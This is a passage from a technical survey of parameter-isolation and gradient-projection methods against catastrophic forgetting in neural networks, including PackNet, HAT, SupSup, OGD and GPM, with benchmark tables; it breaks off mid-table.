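The simplest answer is to give every task a new network. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train an ordinary network, which they call a column, on the first task. For the second task they freeze it and place another column beside it with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it and, through lateral connections, from the corresponding layer of every earlier column:

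$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,\,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,\,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W$ holds the weights within the column, $U$ holds the lateral connections from column $j$, and $f$ is a simple function applied to each unit. Training on task $k$ adjusts only the $W$ and $U$ of column $k$. The lateral connections run only from older columns to newer ones, so nothing a new column learns can affect an older one.

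Because the design rules out forgetting, Rusu and colleagues tested how much the earlier columns help with a new task. They trained networks to play video games by trial and error, and expressed each network's average score over the whole of training as a percentage of the score of a single column trained only on the new game. On altered versions of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209%, while an ordinary network trained on one version and then fully retrained on another averaged 181%. On a more varied set of Atari games, the two approaches scored about the same (132% and 133%), and four columns reached 141%. A two-column control network whose first column was random and untrained scored 134% on Pong, so some of the gain there came from the extra units rather than from earlier learning.

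The drawback is that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, while the number of units grows only in proportion to it. Above the first layer, column $k$ needs one block of weights for itself and one for each of the $k-1$ columns before it. Ten columns need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 blocks per layer, where ten unconnected networks would need ten. Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used less of its capacity than the last, and suggested pruning. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) replaces each lateral block of $d \times d$ weights with two thin matrices holding $2rd$ weights in total, and adds a learned gate that can shut off an unhelpful column. With $d = 512$ and $r = 8$, a lateral block shrinks from 262,144 weights to 8,192, so all 45 lateral blocks in a ten-column layer would together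 hold fewer weights than two of the original ones.

### Packing tasks into a fixed network

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, keep the network at its original size and make room by pruning, which means setting weights to zero.

1. Train the network on the task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights just trained to zero.
3. Retrain the surviving weights for a few passes through the data, to recover the accuracy lost in pruning.
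4. Freeze the survivors and record which task they belong to.
5. Train the next task on the zeroed weights, with all the frozen ones still active, and return to step 2.

When the network runs on an old task, a mask switches off every weight trained later, which restores the network to its state after step 3. The masks take little memory. A weight first used by task 3 is also used by every later task, so only the number of the task that first used it needs to be stored. With four tasks, that number takes two bits per weight, a sixteenth of the 32 bits used by the weight itself.

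Mallya and Lazebnik began with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and added three tasks: classifying bird species, car models and kinds of flowers. The table gives error rates, with PackNet's averaged over all six orders of the added tasks. The first column of results comes from training only an output layer for each new task and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

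| Task | Output layer only | PackNet, 50% pruned after ImageNet | PackNet, 75% pruned after ImageNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 25.72% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 18.08% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 10.09% | 9.75% | 8.65% |
| Total storage | 562 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

PackNet comes within a few points of separate networks at little more than a quarter of the storage. The first row shows that isolation also makes the old task worse, since pruning raised the ImageNet error by 0.9 or 2.5 points before the network was trained on any bird images. But this loss happens only once, while the operator still has the old data and can measure it. If the specification allowed an error of 30%, the operator could tell that pruning by half meets it on the test data and pruning by three quarters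 does not. With a penalty, the damage comes later, when the operator may no longer have the old data.

### Letting the network choose its units

PackNet takes the same fraction for every task, though some tasks need far more of a network than others. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training settle the allocation. Their method, HAT, multiplies the output of each unit by an attention value between 0 and 1 that depends on the task:

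$$a_i^t = \sigma(s\,e_i^t)$$

Gradient descent adjusts the number $e_i^t$ along with the weights, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $s$ controls how steeply it rises. During each pass through the data, $s$ increases from nearly 0 to a large value such as 400. The attention values therefore start near ½, where training can easily move them, and end close to 0 or 1. For example, if $e$ is 0.05, the attention value is 0.51 at $s = 1$ and almost exactly 1 at $s = 400$.

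To protect earlier tasks, HAT scales down the gradient of the weight between units $j$ and $i$:

$$g'_{ij} = \big[1 - \min(a_i^{\le t}, a_j^{\le t})\big]\,g_{ij}$$

where $a^{\le t}$ is the highest attention value that any task so far has given the unit. If earlier tasks used both units, the bracket is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves. If they ignored one of the two, the weight can change freely, because that unit's output is multiplied by roughly 0 whenever the network works on those tasks. The rule errs on the side of caution. When task 1 used only unit $i$ and task 2 used only unit $j$, it freezes the connection between them, though neither task depends on it.

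HAT's loss also penalizes each task for the units it uses, except those that earlier tasks already use. For each task, HAT stores one attention value per unit, which requires far fewer values than storing one per weight. The network in Serrà and colleagues' main experiment had about 7.1 million weights but only 4,544 units with attention values.

That experiment trained networks on eight image collections in random order, repeated ten times, with every method limited to the same number of weights. Serrà and colleagues scored the results with a "forgetting ratio", where 0 matches a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 matches guessing. After eight tasks, HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and unprotected training −0.66. The ratio also falls when a network fails to learn a task in the first place. Progressive networks scored −0.10 after the first task, when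 there was nothing to forget, because the size limit left each column small. On a sequence of ten tasks made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they ended below EWC (−0.21 against −0.18), which shows that a method that forgets nothing can score worse than one that forgets some of what it learned if it has too few weights for each task.

### Choosing connections instead of training them

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduces SupSup, a method that gives the network random weights and never trains them. For each task, training finds a mask, called a supermask, that keeps some connections and removes the others. This works because a large random network contains so many subnetworks that some of them perform well. The operator needs to store only the random seed and the masks, and can regenerate the weights from the seed.

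In Wortsman and colleagues' largest image test, which divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each, SupSup reached 89.6% average accuracy with 195 MB of storage, or about 2 MB per task. Separate networks reached 92.6% with 10,223 MB, or about 102 MB per task. No task in SupSup uses up weights, so the hundredth task has as many to choose from as the first. Only storage grows with the number of tasks, and the researchers also describe a way to hold the masks in a fixed-size memory, which they tried on a small digit problem.

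*ImpressLearn* (2022) objects that SupSup allows no transfer of knowledge between tasks, for the same reason that it allows no interference. This is true of the weights, but the masks can transfer some knowledge. Wortsman and colleagues found that starting a new mask from the average of all the earlier ones improved accuracy on tasks made from CIFAR-100.

*Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks* (Kang, Mina and colleagues, 2022) introduced Winning SubNetworks (WSN), which trains the weights and the masks together. Each weight has a trainable score, and a task's subnetwork consists of the weights with the top $c$% of scores in each layer. The subnetwork may include weights frozen after earlier tasks, which the new task can use but not change. Training updates only the weights that no earlier task uses. PackNet, by contrast, makes each new task use every frozen weight. Kang,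 Yoon and colleagues (2023) argue in a follow-up, *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, that this biases what carries over from one task to the next.

Selective reuse requires a longer record of which tasks use each weight. Any combination of tasks may use a given weight, so ten tasks need ten bits per weight, compared with four in PackNet. Kang and colleagues compress the record with Huffman coding, which gives the most common combinations the shortest codes, and report that storage then grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

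| Method | What is frozen | What later tasks share | Stored for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | All earlier columns | Features of earlier columns, through lateral connections | A new column and its lateral connections |
| PackNet | Weights that survive pruning | All frozen weights | Which weights the task claimed; output layer |
| HAT | Weights between units already in use (almost completely) | Any units, at no charge if already in use | One attention value per unit; output layer |
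| SupSup | All weights, from the start | The random weights; optionally a starting mask | One mask |
| WSN | Weights in any earlier subnetwork | Whichever frozen weights score highly | One mask, compressed with the others; output layer |

In their standard form, all five methods require a task label for each input at test time to select the right column or mask. SupSup can also infer the task from the input, within limits that the next section describes. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) calls the need for task labels a major practical drawback and therefore excludes such methods from its comparisons.

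### How quickly a fixed network fills up

If each task permanently takes 25% of the weights that are still free, the free share after $n$ tasks is $0.75^n$. The table compares this with adding a module for each task, where each module is a quarter the size of the fixed network and has no lateral connections.

| Tasks learned | Share of the fixed network claimed by the latest task | Share still free | Total size of the modules, as a share of the fixed network |
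|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 23.7% | 125% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5.6% | 250% |

After four tasks, the modules together are the same size as the fixed network, and after ten they are two and a half times as large. But the tenth task gets as many parameters as the first, 13 times as many as it would get in the fixed network.

When PackNet prunes 75% after each task, each new task keeps a quarter of the weights that were still free. In Mallya and Lazebnik's main example, PackNet pruned only half of VGG-16's 134 million weights after ImageNet, leaving 67 million free. The next task kept about 17 million of those and the one after that about 13 million, which left 37 million. Error on the cars task rose as fewer weights remained free, from 16.0% when it was the first task added to 18.3% when it was second and 19.9% when it was third.

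A late task is less limited than its share of the weights suggests, because it can also use the frozen weights. Mallya and Lazebnik found that a new task could do well with only 5% of VGG-16's weights reserved for it. On the cars task, reducing the reserved weights to that level raised the error from 15.8% to 17.8%. Under the 25% rule, the seventh task is the first to get less than 5%. But the tasks in their experiments built on features learned from over a million varied photographs, and a network whose first task was narrower would probably have fewer useful features for later tasks.

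In WSN, the decline in free weights depends on how much the tasks have in common. If each task selected 25% of all the weights without regard to earlier choices, it would use a quarter of the remaining free weights, as in the table. Tasks that reuse more weights than this leave more free for later tasks.

An operator who knows the number of tasks in advance can avoid the decline by giving each new task a larger fraction of the weights that are still free. To divide the weights equally among ten tasks, the operator gives the first task a tenth of the free weights, the second a ninth of those remaining, the third an eighth, and so on.

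### Relaxing the separation

Another way to save capacity is to protect fewer weights. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) combines freezing with a weight penalty. After each task, it ranks the weights by importance, using either the Fisher information or the sensitivity of the network's highest output score, which needs no labels. It freezes the top-ranked weights, a few hundred thousand per task in a network of about 11 million. It then applies an EWC-style penalty to their immediate neighbours in the same image filter and lets all other weights change freely. All tasks share one protected region, which grows as tasks arrive. In the test that measured this region, the frozen and penalised weights together never exceeded 27% of the network after ten tasks, whereas the 25% rule would have reserved 94%.

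TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, which the models learned twenty at a time. In the task-incremental setting, SPARS averaged 61.6% accuracy across all stages of training, compared with 49.4% for WSN and 40.3% for SupSup. In the class-incremental setting, it averaged 36.1%, six points above the best earlier method listed. Aldaajani and colleagues took the other methods' scores from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of the lead.

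The paper's own follow-up tests also cast doubt on whether the three-way division produces the gains. At the chosen setting, the penalty's gradient was about 0.001% of the ordinary loss's gradient, and removing the penalty hardly changed accuracy. Freezing 700,000 weights instead of 100,000 for each task after the first changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points and forgetting by about one point. The main body of the network was trained with a step size of 0.00001, compared with 0.9 for the output layer, and such slow training may have limited forgetting by itself. In the class-incremental tests, SPARS also replaces the usual output layer with a statistical classifier, and the choice between two such classifiers changed results by about eight points on most of the TinyImageNet sequence.

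Unlike the stricter schemes, SPARS keeps no mask for each task, so an old task's inputs pass through weights that have since changed. In the class-incremental tests on TinyImageNet, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 15 points from its peak. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that HAT-style methods degrade sharply once capacity runs out. It also lets old tasks' weights change, replacing HAT's hard block on protected weights with small, controlled updates. This did better than HAT on long sequences of tasks, but operators who adopt it have to retest the old tasks after each update.

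### Deciding how much to reserve

The fraction of weights to reserve is easier to choose than λ, because the current task's data are enough to measure how much accuracy is lost by pruning. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest pruning in small steps until the loss is no longer acceptable. That point varies widely between tasks. When Serrà and colleagues used HAT to compress networks trained on single tasks, handwritten digits needed 1.2% of the weights and CIFAR-100 needed 21.4%, and even then CIFAR-100 accuracy dropped from 52.7% to 49.1%. A fixed 25% would have reserved far more weights than the digits needed. An operator who has to meet a specified error limit should stop pruning well before reaching it, since the measured error is only an estimate.

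Which layers tasks can usefully share depends on how the tasks differ. In PackNet's experiments, new tasks needed free weights in the early layers, which detect edges and textures, and training only the output layer left the error on cars at 56%. Rusu and colleagues found that a network that moved from Pong to a mirror-image version kept its early visual layers and relearned the later layer that turns positions into moves. When the new version had noisy images, the network also had to relearn some of its early visual features. The worst results on Atari came from networks that relied entirely on old visual features, so a scheme that makes sharing easy can also hinder learning a new task.

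The operator can detect a shortage of capacity by training a separate network on each new task and comparing its performance on that task with the main network's. This comparison requires no old data. Chaudhry and colleagues call the main network's shortfall intransigence. One large gap may only mean that a task is unusual, but a gap that widens from task to task suggests that the network is filling up. HAT gives an earlier warning because its attention values show how much of the network is in use at any time. If the operator can choose the order of tasks, Mallya and Lazebnik advise putting the hardest or least related one first, when the network has the most room.

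More free weights will not help when similar tasks gain little from each other. To test whether the old weights are useful, the operator can run Rusu and colleagues' control, which replaces the frozen weights with random ones and trains the new task again. If the network learns the task just as well, the old weights are contributing nothing, and the operator may as well use a separate network. Separate networks also make sense when storage is cheap and there are few tasks. In PackNet's experiments with VGG-16, they had the lowest error on all four tasks but needed about 1.6 GB of extra storage.

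## When parameter isolation preserves old behaviour exactly

Parameter isolation is guaranteed to preserve old behaviour only when the old task depends on nothing that changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define parameter isolation as updating only a subset of the parameters, and count it among the methods without formal guarantees. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* holds that progressive networks, PackNet and SupSup do guarantee that nothing is forgotten, provided the operator knows which task each input belongs to. These positions are compatible, because updating only a subset of the weights does not by itself protect an old task that depends on the weights in that subset.

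### The argument for exact preservation

The old path is the part of the system that handles the old task. It includes every stored number that affects the old task's output, and $q$ is the full list of these numbers: weights, biases, any normalization statistics, the mask, the output layer and the input preprocessing settings. Suppose later training changes nothing in $q$ and the system sends an input $x$ down the old path.

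The first layer then receives the same input as before the update. Any layer that receives the same input produces the same output, because everything else it uses is in $q$. Weights that belong to other tasks may have changed, but the mask multiplies them by zero. Applying this step to each layer in turn gives

$$f_{\text{old}}(x;\,q_{\text{after}}) = f_{\text{old}}(x;\,q_{\text{before}}) \quad \text{for every } x$$

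The proof holds for any new data, length of training or shape of the loss, and for every input, including rare cases missing from the old dataset. The score φ of each example therefore stays the same, and so does the average score over any distribution $P$. If the old path met its specification before the update, it still does. For inputs that take the old path, this satisfies Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition of a δ-safe procedure.

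The model that the operator freezes must meet the specification. PackNet freezes the network after pruning and retraining, so a test from before pruning does not show that the frozen network meets it. HAT does not quite meet the proof's conditions because its attention values end close to 0 or 1 but not exactly at them. If a unit has an attention value of 0.0001 on the old task, one ten-thousandth of any change in its output still reaches the next layer. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 before the final test, and blocking all updates to the protected weights, would prevent this.

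### Changes that a gradient mask does not stop

Most implementations freeze weights by setting their gradients to zero, but training can still change them. Weight decay, a common option, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a weight with no gradient loses 0.001% of its value per step and 63% over 100,000 steps. Momentum can also keep a weight moving for a while after its gradient becomes zero.

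Normalization layers cause a less obvious problem. Batch normalization, which many image networks use, rescales each feature $a$ inside the network:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Gradient descent adjusts γ and β during training, but the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² from each batch. It keeps running averages of both to use at test time. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* that this makes normalization layers an exception to methods that control forgetting through gradients. With the usual setting, each new batch supplies 10% of the running average, so after 44 batches of new data, the old task's statistics account for less than 1% of it.

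Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022), in *Continual Normalization*, measured how much forgetting came from the normalization statistics alone. They trained a small network on five shuffled versions of MNIST without protection against forgetting, then tested the same final weights with the running averages and again with statistics computed from all five tasks' training data. With the recomputed statistics, average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.9% and forgetting fell from 18.7 to 15.1 points, so the running averages had caused almost a fifth of the forgetting.

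The size of the effect depends on how much the inputs change. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) found that the first layer's statistics stayed stable when a network learned CIFAR-100 in stages, but that batch normalization could increase forgetting on shuffled digits. Exact preservation allows no drift, so Mallya and Lazebnik fix γ, β and the running averages after the first round of pruning and retraining. Alternatively, group normalization computes statistics from each input separately, so it has none to store. In Pham and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with replay, it reduced forgetting from 9.2 to 7.4 points, but accuracy on newly learned tasks fell from 71.6% to 68.0%.

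Biases are easy to overlook because there are so few of them. If training on a new task can change a bias that the old task uses, every old output may shift. PackNet freezes all biases after the first round.

A shared output layer can change the system's answer even when every old score stays the same. Suppose an image of a 2 scores 4 for "2" and 1 for "3", and the system chooses the digit with the highest score. A later task adds the digit 8, and the new part of the network gives the same image a score of 5 for "8". The system now wrongly answers "8", although the scores for "2" and "3" haven't changed.

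An operator can check for most of these faults without old data. Comparing the stored files before and after the update shows whether anything in $q$ has changed. Because the guarantee covers every input, the operator can also run random images through both versions of the old path. Any difference in the outputs beyond rounding error proves that something has changed. Matching outputs on a few images prove much less than matching files, but this test can catch mistakes in the software that loads the files.

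### Finding the right path

The proof also requires the system to use the old task's path whenever it receives an input from that task. Sometimes a label identifies the task. A car's software may record which country the car is in, and a hospital may record which scanner produced an image. Often there is no such label, and the system has to infer the task from the input.

SupSup infers the task from how confident the network is under each mask. Wortsman and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one class has most of the probability. If one mask gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, their entropies are 0.20 and 0.67, so the system picks the first. Trying every mask separately takes one pass through the network per task. To save time, Wortsman and colleagues blend all the masks in equal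 proportions, run the network once with the blend, and compute how the entropy would change if each mask's share increased. They choose the mask that would lower the entropy fastest. A slower version discards half of the remaining masks at each step.

After learning 250 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled differently, SupSup reached 94.9% accuracy while inferring the task from single images. But each shuffle gives the images a distinctive arrangement of pixels, so the tasks may be unusually easy to tell apart. For digits rotated in steps of ten degrees, Wortsman and colleagues used the slower version and gave it 128 images known to come from the same task. They acknowledge that task inference fails on harder problems when the network is overconfident under the wrong mask.

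Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, tested SupSup on Split CIFAR-10, one image at a time. Accuracy was 50.2% when SupSup used its own method to infer the task, 62.6% when the prediction was the highest output from any task's path, and 96.6% when the task was given.

Their theory explains the gap by splitting class-incremental learning into two problems. For class $j$ of task $k$,

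$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid \text{task } k,\, x)\; \times\; P(\text{task } k \mid x)$$

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is the whole problem in task-incremental learning, and the second is task identification. Freezing the old path preserves only the first. Kim and colleagues measure errors with cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the correct answer. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so if within-task prediction has a loss of at most ε and task identification a loss of at most δ, the combined loss is at most ε + δ. (This δ is different from the threshold in a specification.) They also prove the converse, that a system with a low combined loss must do well on both parts.

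Kim and colleagues then show that identifying the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. If each path can reliably reject inputs from other tasks, the system can choose the path that accepts the input. They tested this by combining HAT with CSI, a training method that uses rotated copies of the images as examples of out-of-distribution inputs. Every figure in the table is the average accuracy after the last task.

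| Test | HAT, task given | HAT, task not given | HAT with CSI, task given | HAT with CSI, task not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 96.7% | 62.7% | 98.7% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 84.0% | 41.1% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 85.0% | 25.6% | 94.3% | 54.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 63.8% | 29.8% | 72.4% | 47.1% |

Dividing CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of 10 hardly changed HAT's accuracy when the task was given, but lowered it by more than 15 points when the task was not given. Smaller tasks have fewer classes to confuse, but having more tasks means there are more wrong paths to choose. CSI helped in every test, partly by improving within-task accuracy, but accuracy was still at least ten points lower without the task given than with it. HAT forgets almost nothing, so most of this gap must come from choosing between tasks.

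A simple calculation shows how this affects a specification. Suppose the old path is 98% accurate and the requirement is 95%. Before the update, every input takes that path and the system passes. The operator then adds a second task and a router, a component that chooses between the paths, which sends 90% of old inputs to the right one. If routing errors are independent of the old path's errors, the share of old inputs that the system routes correctly and then answers correctly is

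$$0.90 \times 0.98 = 0.882$$

The guaranteed accuracy is now only 88.2%, though none of the old path's parameters have changed. Even without assuming independent errors, the share of old inputs that are both routed and answered correctly must lie between 88% and 90%. The system's accuracy can exceed that share only if the wrong path sometimes gives the right answer. That can happen when tasks share their outputs, as with "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", but not when every task has its own classes. If errors are independent, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires the router to be right on at least 96.9% of old inputs.

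Each new task adds another path to which the router might send old inputs, so the operator has to either test the router on old inputs after each update or run the old path only where a reliable label selects it.

### Requirements outside the guarantee

The proof concerns the old path alone. A pedestrian detector that keeps its clear-weather path intact may still miss most pedestrians in snow.

The whole system can therefore fail its specification even when the old path passes and the router makes no mistakes. Suppose the clear-weather path has an error rate of 2%, the snow path has an error rate of 20%, and a quarter of driving is in snow. The combined error rate is 6.5%, which is above a limit of 5%.

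Freezing parameters also preserves the old model's faults. If the model performed badly for a small group of patients, it will still do so after every update, and an operator who discovers this has to unfreeze the parameters to correct it. In PackNet and progressive networks, later tasks use the features of earlier ones, so repairing the first task may change the results on every later task, and the operator would have to retest them all.

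### Protecting directions instead of weights

Freezing individual weights can also protect more than the old task needs. For example, a network might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, both 0 after training on the old task, and an old loss of $5(a-b)^2$. Changing either weight alone raises this loss, so an isolation scheme would freeze both. But the loss depends only on the difference between the weights, so moving both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. If the new task needs both weights to be 1, the network can learn it perfectly without forgetting. EWC with λ = 1 misses this solution because it penalises changes to each weight separately, and it stops with both weights at 0.09 and a new loss of 0.83, compared with 1 before training.

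Gradient projection methods look for harmless directions like this one. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) stores gradients from the old task and removes from each new gradient any part that points along them. If the stored gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$ are at right angles to one another, the projected gradient is

$$g^{\perp} = g - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g^\top g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,g_i$$

In the example, the old task's output depends on $a-b$, so OGD stores the direction (1, −1). The new task's gradient points along (1, 1), which is at right angles to the stored direction, so OGD leaves the gradient unchanged.

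Storing gradients takes memory, since each one is as large as the network. For a network with 11 million weights, 200 gradients take 8.8 GB at the usual four bytes per number. The protection is also only approximate. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, prove that if an old task's gradient lies among the stored directions, a projected step of size η changes its loss only by an amount of order η². This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the gradient is zero at a minimum of the old loss, so even an unprotected first step changes that loss only by order η². The second-order changes cause the forgetting. For real protection, OGD has to store gradients for individual old examples or outputs, which do not cancel out as they do when averaged.

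Even then, a long series of safe-looking steps can cause forgetting. One example is a network with one weight in each of two layers, whose output is $a \times b$. Training on the old task ends at $a = b = 1$, where the output is correctly 1. The stored direction is (1, 1), so OGD allows $a$ to increase by $t$ while $b$ decreases by $t$. The output becomes $(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2$, which is 0.99 when $t$ is 0.1, but 0.75 when $t$ is 0.5 and 0 when $t$ is 1.

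In Singh and colleagues' experiments on three shuffled versions of MNIST, final accuracy on the first version was 79.3% with OGD, 75.7% without protection and 92.8% with Synaptic Intelligence. On split MNIST, OGD kept 99.9% accuracy on the first pair of digits but reached only 42.7% on the last. Forgetting cannot explain the low score, because the network had just trained on that pair. The stored directions may have left too little room to learn, but training was also short, with only two passes over each task's data.

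Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) works on each layer's inputs instead. If a layer has weights $W$ and receives the input $h$ on an old example, GPM restricts the change $\Delta W$ so that $\Delta W\,h = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta W)\,h = Wh$$

and the layer passes on exactly what it did before. Lanzillotta and colleagues use this to prove that GPM freezes the activations on stored inputs at every layer, in a network without bias terms. Unlike OGD's protection, this holds however far the weights move. In the example with output $a \times b$, GPM would allow neither weight to change.

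GPM's guarantee is narrower than that of a frozen path, which preserves the output for every input. With GPM, an old-task input outside the sample may produce activations in unprotected directions, so its output can change. Protecting only the most common directions leaves more directions for new tasks, but then even the outputs for sampled inputs are only approximately preserved. A layer with 512 inputs has only 512 independent directions, and once all of them are protected, its weights can no longer change.

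### The condition for zero forgetting

Lanzillotta and colleagues treat weight freezing and gradient projection as versions of the same idea, and they derive a condition under which an update causes no forgetting. They start from the same quadratic approximation as the derivation of EWC: moving the weights by Δ from a minimum of the old loss changes that loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. At a minimum this amount cannot be negative. If the network has forgotten nothing so far, the update $\Delta_t$ for task $t$ therefore causes no forgetting on any earlier task $o$ when

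$$\Delta_t^\top\Big(\sum_{o<t} H_o\Big)\Delta_t = 0$$

The update must move the weights only in directions where every earlier loss is flat. Freezing meets this condition if the old losses do not depend on the weights that change. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) meets it if the stored gradients span all directions in which the old losses curve.

The condition guarantees zero forgetting only if training on each task ends close to a minimum and the solutions to successive tasks lie close together. Lanzillotta and colleagues note that much of the field relies on both assumptions, and that the quadratic approximation is no longer valid without them. Early stopping, which many trainers use to avoid overfitting, can violate the first assumption. Even an exact minimum of the training loss may not minimise the expected loss, which is what a specification usually concerns.

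The example with output $a \times b$ shows why the second assumption matters. Moving the weights in opposite directions satisfies the condition exactly, because the old loss has no curvature in that direction at the starting point. But the output falls from 1 to 0.75 when each weight moves by 0.5. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) argues more generally that methods based on a local approximation reduce forgetting only if learning stays local, because the approximation error grows with distance from the old solution.

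Lanzillotta and colleagues' analysis also makes a third assumption, block-diagonal curvature, meaning that weights in different groups do not interact in their effect on the loss. Their experiments showed that real networks violate this assumption. At an exact minimum, the violation is harmless if each group's own contribution to forgetting is exactly zero, because the interactions are then zero too. It matters when the contributions are only small. For example, if the groups are 20 layers whose separately estimated contributions add up to 0.01, interactions between the layers could raise the total to as much as 0.2, even if the quadratic approximation is perfect.

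An operator can measure how far an update has moved the weights without using old data. To judge whether that distance is small enough for the approximation to hold, the operator needs either old examples or a bound on the old loss computed before those examples were deleted.

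## How much is forgotten on standard benchmarks

Researchers comparing continual-learning methods keep the test data for every task, so they can measure forgetting that an operator without old data can only estimate. Their results often depend more on the test setting than on the method. On the same digits, EWC can score 99% when the tester tells the network which task it is doing, but 21% when the network must tell all the digits apart.

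### The same methods in three settings

Van de Ven and colleagues tested each family of methods on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. They ran each experiment 20 times on Split MNIST and 10 times on Split CIFAR-100. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Digits: task-incremental | Digits: domain-incremental | Digits: class-incremental | Photos: task-incremental | Photos: domain-incremental | Photos: class-incremental |
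|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.2% | 66.9% | 21.2% | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Separate networks | 99.6% | – | – | 76.8% | – | – |
| Output matching (Learning without Forgetting) | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
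| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8% | – | – | 46.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

In the task-incremental setting, every method looks good compared with plain training. Separate networks are harder to beat, even though here their combined number of weights is the same as a single network's. On the photographs, EWC beat plain training by 15 points but fell half a point short of separate networks. Only output matching and a form of replay that generates old features (79.1%) did better than separate networks. Isolation doesn't guarantee an advantage either, since a scheme that switches off a random set of units for each task reached only 69.9%.

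In the domain-incremental setting, the penalties gain three to seven points over plain training, while replay gains 34 on the digits and 21 on the photographs. The isolation methods have no scores because they require the task's identity. These tests are more artificial than most real updates because each output represents a set of unrelated classes, whereas a pedestrian detector moved from sunshine to snow still detects pedestrians.

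In the class-incremental setting, the penalties fail almost completely. Replay does much better, but it stores 100 images per class, which is a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set and under 2% of MNIST's. Generating whole images instead of storing them gave 90.4% accuracy on MNIST's digits but only 9.7% on CIFAR-100's photographs.

The generative classifier stores no images. It trains a separate model for each class and chooses the class whose model best fits the input, so it is a form of parameter isolation that needs no task label. On the photographs, it came within three points of joint training, but the methods with generative models used up to three times as many parameters as the others.

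All the photograph results also depend on pretraining. Van de Ven and colleagues first trained the network's five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, then froze them. Freezing preserved the visual features in those layers under every method, so the comparison measures forgetting only in the layers above.

### Why class-incremental scores stay near 20%

A network that scores near 20% on split MNIST has usually kept only the last pair of digits. This happens because, as *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* points out, the network has to learn a ten-way classifier while seeing two classes at a time. During the last task, every training image is an 8 or a 9, so raising those two outputs and lowering the other eight reduces the loss on every image, whatever it shows. The network then labels an image of a 2 as an 8 or a 9 too.

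EWC does little to stop this, because it assigns tiny importances to weights when the network's predictions are confident. While learning the earlier digits, the network gave "8" and "9" probabilities close to zero, so the weights behind those outputs received almost no protection. Later training can raise both outputs for all images while barely increasing the penalty.

A better importance estimate would not let the network compare digits from different tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this may require either replay, which allows the comparison during training, or a separate model for each class, which allows it at test time.

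### Three sets of scores for one test

Two other studies ran split MNIST on networks of the same size, with two hidden layers of 400 units each. The table shows how much EWC improved on plain training in each study.

| Study | Runs | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Ven and Tolias | 20 | 87.19% → 98.64% | 59.21% → 63.95% | 19.90% → 20.01% |
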